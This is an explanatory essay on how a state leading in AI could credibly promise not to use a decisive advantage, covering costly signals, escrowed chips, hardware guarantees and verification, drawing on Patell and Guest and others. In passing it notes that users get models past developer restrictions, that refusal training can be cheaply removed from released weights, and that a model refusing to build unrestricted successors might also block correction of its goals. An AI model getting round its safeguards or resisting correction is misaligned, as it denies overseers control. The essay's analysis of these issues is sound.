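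Even if A's agent reported only that B was strong, A could guess that its own defences had a flaw and start looking for it. If A had a 40 per cent chance of finding and repairing the flaw, B's expected loss would be 0.08, and B would still gain overall from the procedure. At 60 per cent, the expected loss would be 0.12, and B would do better to keep its secret and fight.

Leaders would also have to accept a bad deal from an agent that could no longer explain why the deal was necessary. Schlegel and Sun mention the Battle of the 300 Champions, in which the Greek states Sparta and Argos each sent 300 soldiers to settle a dispute without a full war. In Herodotus's account, both sides claimed to have won, and their armies fought anyway.

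Schlegel and Sun say that, in theory, wars should occur only if states lack information or have misaligned preferences. This account leaves out the commitment problem. If the agents discovered that one state was about to pull far ahead, they could forget the details, but they couldn't make that state keep its promises later.

Still, with a reliable version, a strong state could no longer say that proof would expose its weapons, so rivals would have more reason to treat a refusal to provide proof as a sign of weakness. Weak states that benefit from being mistaken for strong ones would therefore have good reason to oppose the technology, or to insist that they didn't trust it.

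## Can the leader promise not to use its lead?

A rival that learns it is about to fall far behind may still choose not to attack if it believes the leader won't use its lead to destroy it. Patell and Guest call the strategy of giving rivals this assurance "restraint". The United States would still build very powerful AI, but would credibly commit not to threaten its rivals' existence. Restraint in this sense does not include slowing down or keeping rivals roughly level.

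A promise of restraint would solve only part of the commitment problem even if the rival fully believed it, because a declining state that is sure to survive may still attack to avoid a bad peace. Restraint matters more when war would be so destructive that only the fear of being destroyed could justify it. In the earlier example with a war cost of 5 units, the promise would work only if it kept the rival's estimate of its chance of being destroyed below 10 per cent.

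### Four kinds of costly signal

Any leader that wanted to avoid an attack would promise restraint, so the rival learns little from the promise alone. A promise may be more believable if the leader loses something by making it or would lose something by breaking it. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) described both approaches. A state can sink costs, by spending money it will not get back, or tie its hands, by arranging to suffer if it breaks its word. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) pointed out that these differ both in when the state takes the loss and in whether the loss depends on what it does later, which gives four combinations.

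| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Does the cost depend on its later actions? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building an international AI safety laboratory |
| Instalment | Later | No | Funding that laboratory every year |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its promise | Publicly vowing never to use AI against another country's sovereignty |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Placing AI chips in a country that could seize them |

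Quek's own examples mostly concern threats. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost, and the upkeep, which he puts at about $260 million a year, is an instalment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because they save lives if the state does go to war. A leader promising restraint needs instead a cost that it recovers by not fighting. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner had already applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 CSET report.

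In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal improved credibility when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* that sunk costs and tied hands both influenced how members of Israel's parliament judged a state's resolve. But a state that can convince others it will fight may be less able to convince them it will show restraint.

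### Why an aggressive leader would pay too

The appendices to *Demonstrating Restraint* model the problem as a game. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader first chooses how much to spend on a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it.

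Suppose that using the advantage is worth 6 units to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and that either would lose 2 units if the rival attacked. The table shows which leaders would accept a sunk cost if doing so were enough to prevent the attack.

| Price of the signal | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays, and gets −1 instead of −2 | Pays, and gets 5 instead of −2 |
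| 3 | Refuses, because −3 is worse than −2 | Pays, and gets 3 instead of −2 |
| 9 | Refuses | Refuses, because −3 is worse than −2 |

If the promise requires a sacrifice of 1, restrained and aggressive leaders will both make it, and the rival learns nothing. Requiring a larger sacrifice makes matters worse. A restrained leader will give up at most 2, because it gains only by avoiding the attack. An aggressive leader also gains the chance to dominate, so it will give up as much as 8 and then wait until it is strong enough to use its lead. If the required sacrifice is 3, only the aggressive leader is willing to make it.

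In an ordinary crisis, a state that is determined to fight will usually spend more to prove it than a bluffer will, so sunk costs can be informative. But when a leader promises not to use its lead, the leader with the worst intentions gains most from being trusted, so sunk costs don't show that the promise is sincere. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader pays them whatever it does with its advantage. Quek adds that a state may stop paying its instalments.

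Tied hands and reducible costs can work because they make breaking the promise less attractive. If breaking it carries a penalty of at least 6, even an aggressive leader does better to keep its word. The rival can then rely on the promise even though it still can't tell whether the leader is aggressive.

Patell and Guest find one case in which a penalty does reveal the leader's type. Suppose an aggressive leader would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused and risk the rival catching up. If the penalty for breaking the promise is also above 8, this leader will refuse to make the promise. The rival infers from the refusal that the leader is aggressive, and attacks.

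### Why the promise may not last

Penalties that look large today may become trivial once the leader has powerful AI. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A loss of $1 trillion is about 3 per cent of a $30 trillion economy, but only 0.3 per cent of one ten times as large. Damage to a country's reputation may also matter less. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other governments usually punish a country that breaks a promise by cooperating less with it later, but a dominant state might not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think such a state would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant, though probably not enough to make its promise credible.

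The second obstacle is called the type shift problem. A restrained government may lose an election, or its members may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. In the example with a 10 per cent threshold, the rival could be certain that today's government was restrained and still attack because of who might govern later. If each of the next two elections had a 6 per cent chance of bringing an aggressive government to power, the combined risk would be about 12 per cent, which is above the threshold.

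A large enough penalty would also restrain a government that became aggressive later. But the leader has to set the penalty in advance, without knowing how much a future government will value dominance. Patell and Guest suggest that regular diplomacy could help by giving the rival repeated evidence of the leader's current aims.

### What would a rival have to verify?

Patell and Guest don't expect any one measure to be enough, so they suggest combining several. The last column of this table is a judgement based mainly on their account of the technology in February 2026.

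| Measure | What the rival would have to verify | Could it do so in February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in model specifications | Every powerful model obeys them, and nobody has since retrained it | It could verify only what the published text says |
| Hardware restrictions | All large groups of chips have them, and nobody has tampered with them | No, the technology was probably years away |
| Assets in escrow | The assets are in place, and losing them would hurt the leader | It could inspect the assets, but not measure the future loss |
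| Weapons that cannot strike first | The locks work, and the leader has no other way to attack | No |

A model specification is a document setting out how a developer wants its AI to behave. American developers could include respect for other countries' sovereignty in theirs, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter. This would send a signal even if the models did not always comply. But users still get models to do things that developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. The government could limit access to versions without the restriction and require an audit whenever someone removed it. A rival would still have to rule out a secret model.

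Hardware could enforce limits more firmly. Patell and Guest discuss flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, mechanisms in the equipment that runs AI. These could stop a system from having particularly threatening capabilities, such as the ability to carry out devastating cyberattacks. But a model that helps with ordinary research may also help invent a weapon, and the weapon might then work without the model. A restriction broad enough to prevent this could block much useful science.

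Assets in escrow are a reducible cost. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. This avoids one problem with a cash deposit, which is that an aggressive leader could wait to get its money back before attacking. But the chips held abroad may become too small a share of the total. If the host held 1 million of America's 5 million chips, the United States would lose a fifth of its computing power by breaking its promise. If it then built another 45 million chips at home, the share would fall to 2 per cent.

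A dominant leader might also take its chips back by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it detected an attack on the rival, so the leader would have to strike both countries at once. Patell and Guest do not think the United States would accept such an arrangement today.

If the leader could make itself unable to dominate its rivals, its promise would not need to be backed by a penalty. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. One example is Eric Drexler's 1987 idea of active shields, or weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. These would have to make up a large part of the leader's arsenal, because otherwise the leader could attack with its other weapons. Their sensors would also have to be hard to fool, since the leader might fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, and the rival might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A missile that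 disables itself in the rival's airspace would be simpler, since it would only have to detect its own location.

Another proposal is to damage the leader's own assets automatically if it strikes first, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres. The UN sanctions on Iran worked in a similar way, since a complaint would bring them back unless the Security Council voted to continue sanctions relief. But a rival that could fake evidence of an American strike could trigger the damage itself and disable American forces.

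Any limit on today's AI must also cover the systems this AI helps to build. A model could refuse to help develop a successor that lacks the same limits, but researchers do not know how to make that behaviour last through many generations of models. Patell and Guest warn that this refusal might also prevent people from correcting dangerous mistakes in an AI's goals.

Congress could strengthen the promise by requiring the president to consult it before using force. A rival can read such a law, but would look for gaps in it. A 2014 bill, never enacted, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. A strike by AI-enabled weapons might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and end within a day. Covert action is even harder to monitor, since in extraordinary circumstances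 the president may tell only eight members of Congress about it.

### How much reassurance is enough?

These measures look weak if the rival is sure the leader will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Patell and Guest think rivals will probably be less certain. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it to end another country's existence.

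Suppose the rival thinks each of these has an even chance of being true, given the ones before it. It then puts the chance of destruction at 12.5 per cent, slightly above its 10 per cent threshold for attacking. The leader can prevent an attack by lowering the rival's estimate of hostile intent from 50 to 40 per cent. Diplomacy, a new law and a published model specification might together achieve that, even though none is a guarantee.

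Disclosing its lead makes it harder for the leader to promise credibly not to use it. If the United States proves that it is far ahead, there is less doubt that it will gain a decisive advantage. Demonstrating a powerful new weapon may also persuade the rival that such an advantage is possible.

| Rival's belief that a decisive advantage is possible | Rival's belief that the leader would get it | Hostile intent must be no more likely than |
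|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 50% | 90% | 22% |
| 80% | 90% | 14% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

A leader that proves its strength therefore has to offer much stronger reassurance than one whose strength is still in doubt. Establishing the restraints before revealing the lead would be safer, because penalties still matter then and the rival needs less persuading. But the leader may not control the timing, because China may learn of the lead through its own monitoring, as IAPS expects.

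Measures meant to reassure can also reveal a lead. Patell and Guest suggest letting more members of Congress oversee secret weapons programmes that use AI, but acknowledge that a rival could take the change as a sign that such weapons are coming. They think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, since a rival could not infer from a change in oversight that the weapons would be decisive.

If the rival expects to catch up, it only needs to trust the promise until it does. Escrow could cover that period if the leader agreed not to recover its assets until several years after reaching a particular level of AI. The two states could use the time to negotiate.

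### Restraint on both sides

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, instead of relying on the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Both countries would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities. Mazarr accepts that they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

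The rival would also have to refrain from attacking now, while the leader's restraint would matter most later, when the rival might be too weak to punish it for breaking its promise. Mazarr would reply that superintelligence will probably arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment will give one country complete dominance. If so, the leader would have many chances to show restraint while the rival could still respond. But an aggressive leader that expected one decisive step at the end could behave well until then.

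Mazarr therefore makes resilience central to his strategy. Frelinger and Mueller also put resilience first, but they want the United States to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as well. If the rival developed such countermeasures too, the leader would gain less from dominance, so a smaller penalty would restrain it. In the earlier example, if the gain fell from 6 to 2, a penalty of 2 would be enough. But the leader would have to tolerate defences that limited its own power.

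*AI and Grand Strategy*, an essay by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen for the American think tank CSIS, uses "restraint" in a different sense. It recommends fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the economic foundations of American power. It does not treat China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat. Such a policy might make the United States look less aggressive, but a later government could reverse it. It would also encourage American AI firms to keep growing, so it could leave a rival just as worried about a widening gap.

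### Would restraint give away an advantage?

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, because a preventive war with a country of similar strength would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. This is their answer to people who object that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable instead of trying to maximise its chance of winning a nuclear war.

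This argument is stronger when an attack would otherwise be more likely. Suppose the United States has a 25 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and that using it would be worth 6 units. Giving up that option loses 1.5 units on average. Suppose also that a preventive war would mean a loss of 20 units. If restraint reduced the likelihood of war from 10 to 2 per cent, it would save 1.6 units on average, slightly more than the United States gave up. If restraint only reduced the likelihood from 2 to 1 per cent, it would save 0.2 units, less than the United States gave up. Burdette and Demelash's judgement that war is unlikely therefore weakens the case for measures that require large sacrifices.

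A government that did not want to dominate would not lose those 1.5 units. It would face only the practical drawbacks, such as less freedom to use its own technology and the risk that a rival might trigger a lock or seize a deposit. Even then, it might not want to let its rivals decide what it must promise. Patell and Guest think respect for other countries' sovereignty is a reasonable demand, but they warn that if the United States could make binding commitments about its AI, adversaries might try to coerce it into commitments it should refuse.
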